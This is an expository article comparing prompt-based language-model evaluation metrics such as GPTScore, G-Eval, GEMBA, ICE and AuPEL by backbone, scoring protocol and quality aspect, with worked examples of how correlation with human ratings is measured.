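# GPTScore, G-Eval and Other Prompt-Based LLM Metrics Compared by Backbone, Scoring Protocol and Quality Aspect

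## What prompt-based metrics are and how they are tested

Automatic evaluation of generated text means scoring a summary, translation or dialogue reply without having a person read it. These tasks have no single right answer. Two good summaries of one news article may share hardly a phrase, and a summary can be fluent but false. Researchers therefore take human ratings as the standard and look for cheaper scores that agree with them. A prompt-based metric is one way to get such a score. A general-purpose language model, with no special training for the job, receives the text and a written instruction (the prompt), and the score comes from the model's output. Almost all work of this kind began in 2023.

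### What overlap with a reference misses

The older metrics need a reference, an answer that a person wrote in advance. BLEU, long the standard in machine translation, counts how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. ROUGE does a similar count for summaries. Neither gives credit for a paraphrase that uses different words. "Rain stopped the match" and "Play ended early because of bad weather" could report the same event but share no words. BERTScore uses BERT, an earlier language model, to turn each word piece into a list of numbers (an embedding) that reflects its meaning in context, then pairs each piece with its closest counterpart in the other text. This gives credit for synonyms, but the score still measures resemblance to one particular answer.

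The reference answer may itself be poor. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had experts rate summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles from 1 to 5. The references averaged 3.26 for coherence, while the article's first three sentences, copied as a summary, averaged 4.16. Many of the references were bullet points run together, some with links and click-bait for other articles.

ROUGE and BERTScore agree only weakly with people. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared several metrics with the human ratings in SummEval, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over four qualities, ROUGE-1 (the single-word version of ROUGE) reached 0.19 and BERTScore 0.23. Agreement is weakest when summaries rephrase the article freely. In tests of factual consistency, BERTScore's correlation with human judgments was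 0.58 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which tend to copy from the article, and 0.02 on summaries from the XSum news dataset, which rephrase much more.

Evaluators trained for the purpose did better. UniEval, which treats evaluation as answering questions about a text, reached 0.47 on the same SummEval average. But judging a new quality could require new data and more training. Models that follow instructions don't need this training. *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) covered 22 qualities, each with a one-line definition. Fluency, for instance, became the question "Is the generated text well-written and grammatical?" However, results shift with the wording of the prompt, and the method is slow. *Leveraging Large Language Models for NLG Evaluation*, a survey (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), timed ROUGE at about 446 summaries a second and one GPT-4-based metric at about 1.5.

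### Backbone, aspect and scoring protocol

A prompt-based metric combines a backbone, an aspect and a scoring protocol. The backbone is the language model that does the judging, such as GPT-4. The aspect is the single quality being judged, such as coherence or factual consistency. The scoring protocol is how a score is obtained from the model. For the same backbone and aspect, the protocol could be to ask the model for a rating from 1 to 5 (a Likert rating), ask it which of two summaries is better (a pairwise comparison), or compute the probability it assigns to a summary without asking it for a judgment.

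Li and colleagues sort protocols into six groups: continuous scores, text probability, Likert ratings, pairwise comparison, ensembles of several evaluators, and an "advanced" group for methods that add reasoning steps, worked examples or fine-grained checks. The groups overlap. For example, G-Eval is in the advanced group because of its reasoning steps, although it ends by prompting the model for a rating from 1 to 5.

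Most of these metrics are reference-free, meaning they need no human-written answer for comparison, though they usually need the source, such as the article behind a summary. The survey also separates fine-tuned evaluators, which researchers have trained further on examples of evaluation, from prompted ones, which are used as released. Fine-tuning a small open model saves the cost of repeated calls to a large commercial one. The distinction is blurred, however, because nearly all fine-tuned evaluators learn to imitate the judgements of strong closed models such as GPT-4.

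Surveys also disagree about which metrics count as prompt-based. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) groups GPTScore with metrics that derive a score from a model's internals, not with prompting metrics, because GPTScore doesn't ask the model to evaluate anything. Li and colleagues count it as prompt-based because a written prompt affects the score. The broader definition is more convenient for comparing protocols because it includes the probability metrics.

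Two protocols use token probabilities. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For example, if the prompt contains an article and asks for a summary, and the summary being evaluated is "Rain delayed the match", the model might give "Rain" a probability of 0.2, "delayed" 0.5, "the" 0.8 and "match" 0.5, each based on all the text before it. The product of these, 0.04, is the probability of the whole summary. GPTScore uses the logarithm of a probability like this as its score.

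If the prompt ends by asking for a mark from 1 to 5, the next token should be a digit, and the model might assign a probability of 0.3 to "3", 0.6 to "4" and 0.1 to "5". G-Eval weights each mark by its probability and takes the average, here 3.8. Companies that sell access to closed models often withhold these probabilities. One can estimate the probabilities of the five marks by asking the model many times, but there is no comparable method for the probability of a whole text.

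### Correlation with human ratings

Meta-evaluation means testing a metric against human ratings. The metric scores a set of texts that people have already rated, and a correlation coefficient between −1 and 1 summarises how well its scores agree with the ratings. Three coefficients are commonly used.

Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line when one plots the metric's scores against the human ones, so the size of the gaps between scores matters. Spearman's ρ replaces each score by its rank and asks how well the ranks line up. Kendall's τ works on pairs of texts. A pair is concordant if the metric and the people put the same text ahead, and discordant if they put different texts ahead. The usual version, τ-b, allows for ties:

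τ-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the metric's scores, and T₂ is the number tied only in the human ratings.

Ties matter because language models tend to answer in whole numbers. As an example, five invented summaries can be scored with a metric that gives decimals and with the same metric rounded to whole numbers.

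| Summary | Human rating | Metric, decimal | Metric, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4.3 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3.2 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |

Five summaries make ten pairs. The decimal scores put A and B in the wrong order, and D and E too, which leaves eight concordant pairs and two discordant ones, so τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. Rounding turns both wrong pairs into ties, which drop out of the numerator, and τ-b rises to 8/√(8 × 10), or 0.89, even though the rounded scores carry less information. Pearson's r rises only from 0.91 to 0.95. If the decimal scores had ordered every pair correctly, rounding would have lowered τ from 1 to 0.89. Ties help when a metric's finer distinctions are little better than guesses. Getting one of the two close pairs right and the other wrong gives 0.80, which is still below the rounded score.

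When Liu and colleagues replaced G-Eval's averaged ratings with whole-number ones, which often tie, τ on SummEval rose from 0.418 to 0.446 while Spearman's ρ fell from 0.514 to 0.502. They warned against reading the higher τ as better evaluation. Human ratings also have ties. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a tie ratio of 0.67 for SummEval's consistency ratings and 0.53 for fluency, against 0.10 for coherence. The consistency ratings therefore contain rather few distinctions for a metric to get right.

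### One document at a time, or all at once

A correlation coefficient also depends on how the texts are grouped. With 100 articles and 16 summaries of each, one can compute a correlation over the 16 summaries of each article and average the 100 results. This is variously called summary-level, sample-level, document-level or input-level correlation, and it tests whether a metric can rank competing summaries of the same article. One can also pool all 1,600 summaries and compute a single dataset-level correlation, which also requires the metric's scores to be comparable across articles. Pooling can overstate a metric's quality, because a score that reflected only how hard an article is to summarise could show some correlation over the pool but would show none within any one article. System-level correlation averages each system's scores over all articles and then correlates the 16 averages.

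The level at which correlation with human ratings is computed can affect the result more than the choice of metric does. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate texts from 1 to 5 across thirty sets of human ratings. For the same GPT-4 Turbo ratings, the average correlation was 0.92 at system level, 0.51 over the pooled data and 0.31 among the outputs of a single system. System-level scores average over a hundred or so texts, which cancels most of the errors on individual ones, so a high system-level correlation is weak evidence that the score for one summary can be trusted.

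They also tested the correlation measures, checking how reliably each could tell two metrics apart and whether it ranked 32 metrics the same way on two random halves of the data. Pearson's r over pooled data did best on both tests, and system-level rank correlations did worst. These results support pooling on statistical grounds, but they don't solve the problem of article difficulty.

Published papers mix the levels. Fu and colleagues compute correlations per sample for summaries and translations but over the whole dataset for dialogue. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) reports a dataset-level Pearson's r and a document-level Kendall's τ in the same table, and explains the difference in an appendix. The two levels gave similar results when Chiang and Lee recomputed Pearson's r both ways for dialogue, but readers cannot assume they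 always will. ROUGE-1's τ for consistency on SummEval is 0.53 in the system-level results of Fabbri and colleagues and 0.13 in the summary-level results of Liu and colleagues. Some of that gap may come from the references, since Fabbri and colleagues used eleven per article.

Chiang and Lee could not reproduce G-Eval's published correlations from the GPT-4 responses and code its developers released. They also found that the caption and column headings of the G-Eval paper's dialogue table name different correlation coefficients. A difference of a few hundredths in correlation between metrics from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

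### The benchmarks

SummEval, the most common test bed, contains 100 news articles, each with 16 machine summaries from systems published between 2017 and 2019. Five crowd workers and three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four aspects. Coherence is whether the sentences form an organised whole, consistency is whether the article supports every statement, fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, and relevance is whether the summary picks out the important content. Most systems score close to the top on consistency and fluency, which accounts for the many ties.

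For dialogue, metrics papers use human ratings of replies to conversations from Topical-Chat, a dataset in which each speaker draws on supplied facts. *USR* (Mehri and Eskénazi, 2020) collected these ratings. It took 60 conversations, generated four replies to each with a neural model, and added the original reply and a newly written human one, for 360 replies in all. The aspects commonly used are naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether the reply uses the supplied fact). Some judgements are on a three-point scale and others are yes or no, so the scales are coarser than SummEval's.

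*Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020) introduced FED, which covers both single replies and whole conversations. It has human annotations for eighteen qualities, including whether a system recovers from its errors and whether it is inquisitive. The paper also proposed a metric similar to the later probability protocols. The score is the likelihood that a dialogue model, taking the user's part, assigns to particular follow-up remarks.

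The QAGS benchmark is named after a metric that generates questions from a summary and looks for the answers in the source. It contains human judgements of consistency only, for summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Metrics that rely on shared wording perform far worse on the XSum half.

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs a shared task in which metrics compete to match human judgements. Its recent data use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which expert annotators mark a translation's errors by category, and those errors determine its score. MQM scores are much finer than five-point ratings. In the Chinese–English news portion of the 2023 data, with 16 systems and 376 source texts, human scores can take 251 values, compared with 13 for the average of three SummEval experts' ratings. The method of correlation has also changed from year to year. The 2022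 task used three ways of grouping individual translations, while the 2021 and 2023 tasks used one.

### How far people agree with each other

A metric cannot agree reliably with human ratings that are unreliable. Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement among their raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts, but the experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they revisited the ratings that differed most. They still disagreed most about relevance and coherence. The crowd's average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts', so a metric that matched one group would not have matched the other.

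The alpha of 0.71 does not set an upper limit on correlations with the expert scores, because alpha and a correlation coefficient are different quantities and the average of three experts is more stable than any one expert's scores. It may also overstate the experts' agreement, since they could see each other's scores in the second round. It does show that the SummEval standard took some negotiation to produce, even though the summaries visibly varied in quality.

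Human ratings become an even less reliable standard when the text is better. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which annotators compared news summaries by freelance writers with summaries by GPT-3.5, and agreement between the annotators was only 0.07. When agreement is that low, a metric's low correlation with human ratings may be due as much to the ratings as to the metric.

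## The metrics side by side: backbone, protocol and aspects

Most prompt-based metrics target one kind of text. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) introduced GEMBA, which gives GPT models a sentence and its translation and asks how good the translation is. *LLM-Eval* (Lin and Chen, 2023) has a model score a reply in an open-ended conversation on several aspects in a single answer. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) gave models the same instructions and questions that human raters of short stories received.

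Two metrics for summaries incorporate human ratings. ICE, from *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning* (Jain, Keshava and colleagues, 2023), opens the prompt with a few summaries and their human scores. AutoCalibrate, from *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), uses GPT-4 to draft scoring criteria from rated texts. AuPEL, from *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), tests whether a text suits a particular user.

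These six designs compare with GPTScore and G-Eval as follows. Data-to-text means writing a sentence from a table of facts.

| Metric (all 2023) | Backbones tested | What the model produces | Where the score comes from | Aspects | Tasks | Reference needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTScore | 19 models from the GPT-3, GPT-2, OPT and FLAN-T5 families | Nothing new | Probability of the text itself | 22 | Dialogue, summaries, translation, data-to-text | Optional |
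| G-Eval | text-davinci-003, GPT-4 | A rating on a short scale | Average of the possible ratings, weighted by probability | Coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance; for dialogue, also naturalness, engagingness, groundedness | Summaries, dialogue | No |
| GEMBA | Nine GPT models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 | A number from 0 to 100, a star rating or a quality label | The answer itself | Overall quality | Translation | Optional |
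| LLM evaluation (Chiang and Lee) | T0, text-curie-001, text-davinci-003, ChatGPT | Free text with a rating from 1 to 5 | Rating picked out of the text, three answers per story (one with ChatGPT) | Grammaticality, cohesiveness, likability, relevance; for news titles, fluency and preserved meaning | Stories, news titles altered to fool a classifier | No |
| LLM-Eval (Lin and Chen) | Claude v1.3, Claude Instant v1.0, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, text-davinci-003 | Scores for all aspects at once, 0–5 or 0–100 | The answer itself | Mainly appropriateness, content, grammar, relevance | Dialogue | Optional |
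| ICE | text-davinci-003 | A number from 0 to 1 | The answer itself | Coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance | Summaries | For relevance only |
| AutoCalibrate | GPT-4 | A rating under criteria that GPT-4 wrote | The answer itself | Coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance, informativeness, naturalness | Summaries, data-to-text | No |
| AuPEL | PaLM 2-IT-L by default | A choice between two texts | Wins, ties and losses, from 40 calls per pair | Quality, relevance, personalisation | Reviews, Reddit posts, emails | No |

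All of these backbones are now several generations old, and the same name can refer to different models. "ChatGPT" was text-chat-davinci-002 for Kocmi and Federmann and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 for Lin and Chen, while Chiang and Lee used the public website and could not control its settings. The choice of model can make a large difference. Kocmi and Federmann tested three models that many people would call GPT-3.5, using the same 0–100 prompt with a reference, and the models ranked 81.0%, 86.5% and 88.0% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as human judges.

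Li and colleagues list nine more prompt-based metrics in their survey, with the backbones, classes and aspects below.

| Metric | Backbones listed | Class | Method | Aspects listed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore (2021) | BART | Probability | Probability of the text, given the source or a reference | Seven, including consistency, fluency and adequacy | Translation, summaries, data-to-text |
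| FairEval (2023) | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | Pairwise | Choice between two responses, with corrections for their order | None | General responses |
| DRPE (2023) | GPT-3 | Ensemble | One model in several roles compares a summary with a reference | Consistency, coherence, relevance, fluency, interest, usefulness | Summaries |
| ChatEval (2023) | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | Ensemble | Evaluators with different roles discuss the text | Naturalness, coherence, engagement, groundedness | Dialogue, general responses |
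| WideDeep (2023) | ChatGPT | Ensemble | Several evaluators | Coherence, relevance, harmlessness, accuracy | General responses |
| PRD (2023) | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Vicuna, Claude, Bard | Ensemble | Evaluators compare two responses and discuss their choices | Informativeness, coherence | General responses |
| FActScore (2023) | ChatGPT | Advanced | A check of each separate fact | Factuality | Long-form text |
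| EAPrompt (2023) | ChatGPT, text-davinci-003 | Advanced | Analysis of translation errors by type, then a score | None | Translation |
| ALLURE (2023) | GPT-4 | Advanced | Repeated auditing, with worked examples in the prompt | Consistency, coherence, fluency, relevance | Summaries, general responses |

BARTScore differs from the other metrics because BART, an earlier model, doesn't follow written instructions the way GPT-3 and its successors do. Fu and colleagues also describe two versions that use BART after further training on summaries and paraphrases. That training was not for evaluation, so BARTScore still falls, barely, on the prompt-based side of the survey's division.

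### Six classes, and metrics that fit several

The survey by Li and colleagues has score-based, Likert-style, probability, pairwise, ensemble and advanced classes. They define a score-based metric as one in which the model gives a continuous quality score, and a Likert-style metric as one in which the model assigns the text to a quality level or label.

Their example prompts don't clearly separate score-based from Likert-style evaluation. The score-based example uses a mark from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), which most researchers would call a Likert rating. The Likert example is a yes-or-no question about whether a text is consistent with its source. It fits the definition because the answers are labels, although two labels hardly make a scale.

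Models asked for a continuous score mostly reply in round numbers. When GPT-4 rated translations from 0 to 100 without a reference, it gave exactly 95 to about 60% of them. A finer scale may not help much. For one set of dialogue data, Lin and Chen found that the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.378 on a scale of 0 to 5 and 0.376 on a scale of 0 to 100.

G-Eval, which the survey classes as "advanced", would also fit two other classes. Its mark from 1 to 5 is a Likert rating, and the weighted average of the marks is a continuous score. Its test of factual consistency ends in a yes/no question, like the survey's Likert example. The evaluation steps that make it "advanced", which the model writes for itself, contribute little to its performance. Liu and colleagues found that removing them lowered GPT-4's average rank correlation on SummEval from 0.514 to 0.500, while replacing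 GPT-4 with text-davinci-003 lowered it to 0.401.

ICE is under "Score" in the survey's table and under "Advanced" in its taxonomy figure. Either label is defensible, since the model outputs a number after seeing worked examples. In an earlier version of the survey, Li and colleagues discussed ICE with the score-based metrics, so the table entry may be a leftover. AutoCalibrate is Likert-style in both the table and the figure, but the survey's text covers it again under advanced evaluation. PRD is listed only as an ensemble, but its evaluators choose between two responses, so it is also pairwise, like FairEval. GEMBA's double label, "Score/Likert", is fair because its four prompts include both kinds.

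The classes overlap because they describe different parts of a metric, so one label can't fully describe any metric. "Score", "Likert" and "pairwise" describe what the model outputs, and "probability" describes where the number comes from. "Advanced" mostly describes what the model reads or writes before its answer, and "ensemble" describes how many evaluators take part.

### Where the survey and the papers differ

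The survey's backbone entries are often incomplete. It lists "GPT3" for GPTScore, but 14 of the 19 models that Fu and colleagues tested belong to other families. The 19 models range from 80 million to 175 billion parameters. The survey also lists only 12 of GPTScore's 22 aspects. For GEMBA it lists "ChatGPT", although Kocmi and Federmann tested nine GPT versions and used GPT-4 by default. They had results for seven, because GPT-2 and Ada, a small GPT-3 model, gave no usable answers.

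G-Eval (Liu et al.) used text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, although its entry reads "ChatGPT/GPT-4". OpenAI supplied token probabilities for text-davinci-003 but not for GPT-4, so for GPT-4 the protocol estimates them by asking the model 20 times.

"ChatGPT" is also the only backbone listed for Chiang and Lee's method, which the survey calls "LLM_eval". This is easily confused with LLM-Eval, Lin and Chen's dialogue metric, which appears in the survey's taxonomy but not in its table. Chiang and Lee tested four models, and two of them, T0 and text-curie-001, showed no clear preference for human-written stories over stories by GPT-2. The table therefore leaves out the cases in which the same protocol failed. Its list of tasks can be incomplete too. AutoCalibrate is ticked only for summaries, yet its listed aspects include naturalness, which Liu, Yang and colleagues tested only on data-to-text.

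A tick in the "REF" column means that the metric does not use the source text. It does not show whether the metric needs a reference. GEMBA has no tick, although it works with or without a reference. The survey does state that DRPE compares each summary with a reference and that BARTScore can use one.

### Four questions to ask of any metric

Four questions separate what the six classes mix together:

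- What must the model output?
- How does one get a number from that output?
- What reasoning or examples come before the answer?
- How does one combine several calls to the model?

| | GPTScore | G-Eval | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | None, because the text already exists | A rating, such as 1 to 5 for coherence or 1 to 3 for engagingness | A number from 0 to 100, one to five stars, or one of five labels |
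| Number | Sum of the log probabilities of the text's tokens, equally weighted | Each possible rating times its probability, added up | The number in the answer, with labels converted to 0–4 |
| Before the answer | Task and aspect description, and optional worked examples | Criteria and evaluation steps that the model wrote | An instruction only |
| Several calls | One pass over the text | One call with text-davinci-003, 20 with GPT-4 | One call per translation, repeated only if the answer is invalid |

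G-Eval with GPT-4 combines 20 sampled answers into a score by weighting each rating by its frequency, which is the same as taking the plain average. For example, six 3s, twelve 4s and two 5s give 3.8. The method therefore resembles Chiang and Lee's, which averages three sampled ratings when it compares text-davinci-003 with human raters. The two differ in their evaluation steps and number of samples. With 20 samples, the score can change only in steps of 0.05.

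GEMBA also averages scores, but over different texts. Kocmi and Federmann asked for one score per translation and averaged these to rate a translation system, which does not improve the score of any single translation. GPT-4 ranked whole systems better than the best trained metrics did, but its correlation with human judgements of single translations was only comparable to theirs.

GEMBA extracts its scores from the model's text output. When a model adds an explanation, GEMBA keeps the first number. A two-star rating might appear as "2", "two", a pair of star symbols or a word in the language of the translation. When an answer falls outside the permitted range, GEMBA makes the sampling more random and takes the first valid reply. Fewer than 1% of answers were invalid for almost all combinations of model and prompt.

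The model's output also depends on how many aspects each call covers. In LLM-Eval, a single call returns scores for appropriateness, content, grammar and relevance in a fixed format. G-Eval uses a separate prompt for each aspect, which requires more calls but leaves room for a detailed definition and separate evaluation steps.

### Worked examples before the score: ICE

ICE's prompt contains four example summaries, each followed by a human score between 0 and 1, then a new summary for the model to score. The prompt also includes the article when the model scores consistency, and a reference summary when it scores relevance. For fluency and coherence, it includes only the summaries and scores. Jain and colleagues set aside 64 SummEval summaries as a pool of examples and tested ICE on the other 1,536.

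Uniform sampling drew the four examples at random, and stratified sampling drew one from each quarter of the score range. For consistency, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.486 with uniform sampling and 0.298 with stratified sampling. For the other three aspects, stratified sampling was better by 0.02 or 0.03. Because SummEval's consistency ratings cluster near the top, random examples mostly had high scores, and the model gave mostly high scores too. Examples from the whole range moved its scores towards the middle. The examples therefore show the model how the raters spread their scores as well as what the aspect means.

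ICE is hard to compare with metrics that use no examples because its prompt contains marks from the same raters whose marks are used to test it. With uniform sampling, ICE had a higher rank correlation than the trained metric UniEval on consistency (0.486 against 0.433) and a much lower one on coherence (0.476 against 0.591). On relevance, UniEval was slightly ahead on Spearman's ρ and ICE was ahead on Kendall's τ, where ties among ICE's scores may have helped. Across three random sets of four examples, tested on 200 summaries, the correlation for an aspect varied by up to about 0.07, which is more than ICE's lead on consistency.

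Jain and colleagues also applied ICE to summaries by a GPT-3 model, T0 and BRIO, a trained summariser. Three annotators preferred GPT-3's summaries overall, followed by BRIO's and T0's. ICE ranked the systems in the same order, but ROUGE-L ranked GPT-3 last. This is stronger evidence against ROUGE than for ICE, because there were only three systems to rank and ICE ran on a model from the same family as the GPT-3 summariser, which it ranked first by 0.937 to 0.929.

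### Many calls and one verdict: AuPEL

AuPEL combines repeated calls because a model that chooses between two texts may favour one for its position in the prompt. Wang and colleagues ran every comparison 40 times, 20 in each order, and combined the answers into a win, a tie or a loss. To rank more than two systems, they converted these results into Elo ratings, the method chess uses to rank players.

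Personalisation is difficult for anyone but the intended user to judge, so Wang and colleagues instead show the model examples of the user's writing and ask which text the same person is more likely to have written. The relevance prompt shows the topic instead of the user's writing, and the quality prompt shows neither and asks which text is more fluent and cohesive.

In the main test, Wang and colleagues assumed that a user's own text was better than one by T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, and that T5-XXL's was better than one by the smaller T5-XL. They used this order, rather than human ratings, as the standard. AuPEL's agreement with it was 13 to 22% higher than trained human raters'. When choosing between a user's own text and T5-XXL's, AuPEL picked the user's about 90% of the time, against about 70% for the raters. However, an evaluator could do well on this choice by telling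 human writing from machine writing, without recognizing personal style.

A further experiment avoids that problem because T5-XXL wrote both texts, one based on the user's past writing and the other on a different user's. Texts based on the right user's writing won 68.3% of the comparisons on personalisation, compared with 53.6% on quality and 56.2% on relevance. AuPEL therefore detected something specific to the user, though not very reliably.

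Replacing the topic instead of the past writing separated the aspects less clearly. Texts on the right topic won 96.4% of the comparisons on relevance and 51.8% on quality, as expected if the aspects are separate. But they also won 68.2% on personalisation, almost exactly the effect of the wrong writing history. Wang and colleagues explain that the topic was a title or opening sentence written by the user, so it carried some of the user's style. The model may also have treated off-topic texts as less likely to be the same person's work, in which case its verdicts on personalisation partly measured relevance.

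## Scoring by the probability of the text: GPTScore

GPTScore assumes that a language model prompted with "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text", followed by an article, will give a higher probability to a fluent summary than to a clumsy one. If it does, that probability can serve as the score.

### BARTScore, the predecessor

Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, had already built a metric on this idea. BART reads one text and writes another, and its developers trained it to restore damaged passages. Yuan and colleagues scored an output y, given an input x, as

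BARTScore = Σₜ ωₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

where yₜ is the token at position t and ωₜ is its weight. They gave every token the same weight. They had also tried ignoring common function words, favouring rare words, and weighting each token by its prior probability, but none of these did better.

The choice of x and y determines what the score measures. With the article as x and the summary as y, the score reflects faithfulness to the source. With a reference as x and the output as y, it reflects whether the output's content is expected given the reference. Swapping the reference and the output tests whether the output contains enough to reproduce the reference, and averaging the two scores measures overlap in meaning.

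BARTScore beat the best earlier metrics in 16 of 22 test settings, but it often relied on fine-tuning or added phrases. On SummEval, fine-tuning BART on news summaries raised its rank correlation with human ratings of coherence from 0.322 to 0.448. On the XSum half of QAGS, where summaries rephrase freely, plain BART had a correlation of 0.009 with human judgements of factual consistency, and the fine-tuned version reached only 0.184. Yuan and colleagues also inserted short phrases such as "in summary" before the text. Almost all of these phrases improved results for aspects concerning shared content, but few did for factual accuracy. The metric was also worse at ranking systems that copy whole sentences from the article than systems that write their own.

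### The formula and the prompt

GPTScore replaces BART with a model that follows instructions, so a written description can specify the aspect:

GPTScore(h | d, a, S) = Σₜ wₜ log p(hₜ | h₁ … hₜ₋₁, T(d, a, S), θ)

Here h is the text under evaluation, d is the task description, a is the aspect definition, and S is the source or reference. The template T arranges d, a and S into a prompt, θ denotes the backbone's parameters, and wₜ is again the same for every token.

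For summaries, the plain prompt is the article followed by "Tl;dr", short for "too long; didn't read", which often introduces a summary online. The full prompt adds an instruction before the article. To score coherence instead of fluency, one changes "fluent and grammatical" to "coherent" in the instruction. Only a word or two in a prompt that contains a whole article therefore specifies the aspect. Those words improve the ranking of summaries only if they raise the probability of good summaries more than that of bad ones.

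### Adding up or averaging

Suppose an article reports that rain held up a match for two hours. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones.

| Summary | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Average log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain delayed the match | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | −3.22 | −0.80 |
| Rain delayed the match by two hours | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 | −4.93 | −0.70 |
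| Rain delayed the match by three hours | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 | −6.32 | −0.90 |

The sum ranks the four-word summary first, while the average ranks the correct seven-word summary first. A probability is never above 1, so its logarithm is never above zero. An extra token can therefore never raise the sum, which favours short texts. The average rises whenever the new tokens are more predictable than the earlier ones, as "hours" is after "by two". It doesn't fall simply because a text is longer, but padding with stock phrases can raise it.

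Both methods rank the false summary last. The wrong number lowers the sum by 1.39, whatever the length of the text. It lowers the average by 0.20 here, but would lower it by only 0.02 in a 60-token summary, a difference that an unusual but correct name could easily outweigh.

Equal weights can mean either a sum or an average, because each weight could be 1 or one divided by the number of tokens. Later papers have also differed on BARTScore, which *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) gives as an average and *DiffScore* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives as a sum. The difference matters mainly when the competing texts differ in length.

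### Source, reference or a question

For summaries, Fu and colleagues condition on the article, because the human raters judged each summary against its article. For translation and data-to-text, the prompts ask the model to rewrite a text, add "In other words," and then give a second text. One of the two texts is the reference and the other is the output being scored. The body of the paper describes both tasks as conditioned on the source, but the reasons it gives (the source is in a foreign language or isn't ordinary prose) only make sense for conditioning on a reference. In practice, GPTScore needs a reference for these two tasks but not for summaries.

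For dialogue, GPTScore uses a different method. The prompt contains the conversation and a question such as "Are the responses of AI interesting?", with "Yes" and "No" as the options, and the score is the probability of "Yes", not of the reply itself. One question is whether the replies are generic or specific, which "Yes" doesn't answer.

This affects how much evidence there is for the assumption behind GPTScore. Fu and colleagues describe their test as covering four tasks and 37 datasets, but they count each pairing of a dataset with an aspect separately. There are nine datasets, and the two levels of the dialogue data account for 18 of the 37 pairings. So nearly half of the test, and most of the more unusual aspects, use the probability of an answer to a question, which is closer to the rating protocols than to BARTScore.

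### What instructions and examples added

Fu and colleagues compared three settings: a plain prompt, a prompt with an instruction, and a prompt with an instruction and worked examples. For summaries, they compared only the first two. They used random subsets of the data to limit the cost of calling GPT-3. The table lists selected rank correlations with human ratings, averaged over the 19 backbones.

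| Data and aspect | Plain | Instruction | Instruction and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, coherence | 0.380 | 0.402 | |
| SummEval, consistency | 0.404 | 0.414 | |
| SummEval, fluency | 0.358 | 0.372 | |
| SummEval, relevance | 0.313 | 0.322 | |
| NEWSROOM summaries, coherence | 0.715 | 0.715 | |
| Chinese–English translation, accuracy | 0.274 | 0.278 | 0.297 |
| Chinese–English translation, fluency | 0.102 | 0.111 | 0.160 |
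| Chinese–English translation, overall | 0.310 | 0.321 | 0.333 |
| BAGEL restaurant descriptions, naturalness | 0.277 | 0.298 | 0.332 |
| SFRES restaurant descriptions, informativeness | 0.255 | 0.247 | 0.240 |

Instructions usually helped, but by only 0.01 or 0.02 on SummEval. GPTScore reached most of its agreement with human raters with "Tl;dr" alone. In the same test, fine-tuning BART on news summaries raised BARTScore's correlation for coherence from 0.297 to 0.425, nearly six times the gain from instructions. The fine-tuned BARTScore beat the average GPTScore with instructions on coherence, fluency and relevance, and lost only on consistency. GPTScore with the better backbones overtook it on some aspects.

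Performance on NEWSROOM barely improved for any aspect. The dataset has summaries from only seven systems, which Yuan and colleagues describe as easy to tell apart, and plain BART already reached 0.703 for coherence there. A metric can do well on such data without following an instruction.

Examples mattered more than instructions for the accuracy and fluency of translations, while the two contributed about equally to the overall score. The correlation for accuracy levelled off at around four examples. Averaged over the five GPT-3 models, it was 0.271 with no examples, 0.267 with one or two, 0.301 with four, 0.297 with eight and 0.309 with twelve. One or two examples made the smallest model worse, which Fu and colleagues put down to the narrowness of so small a sample. On the SFRES data, the correlation for informativeness fell with each addition to the prompt.

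### When a probable text is not a good one

GPTScore's assumption that better text is more probable can fail in both directions. A stock phrase is probable but adds nothing, and a false statement is probable if it describes what usually happens. A precise verb or an unexpected but true detail can be improbable.

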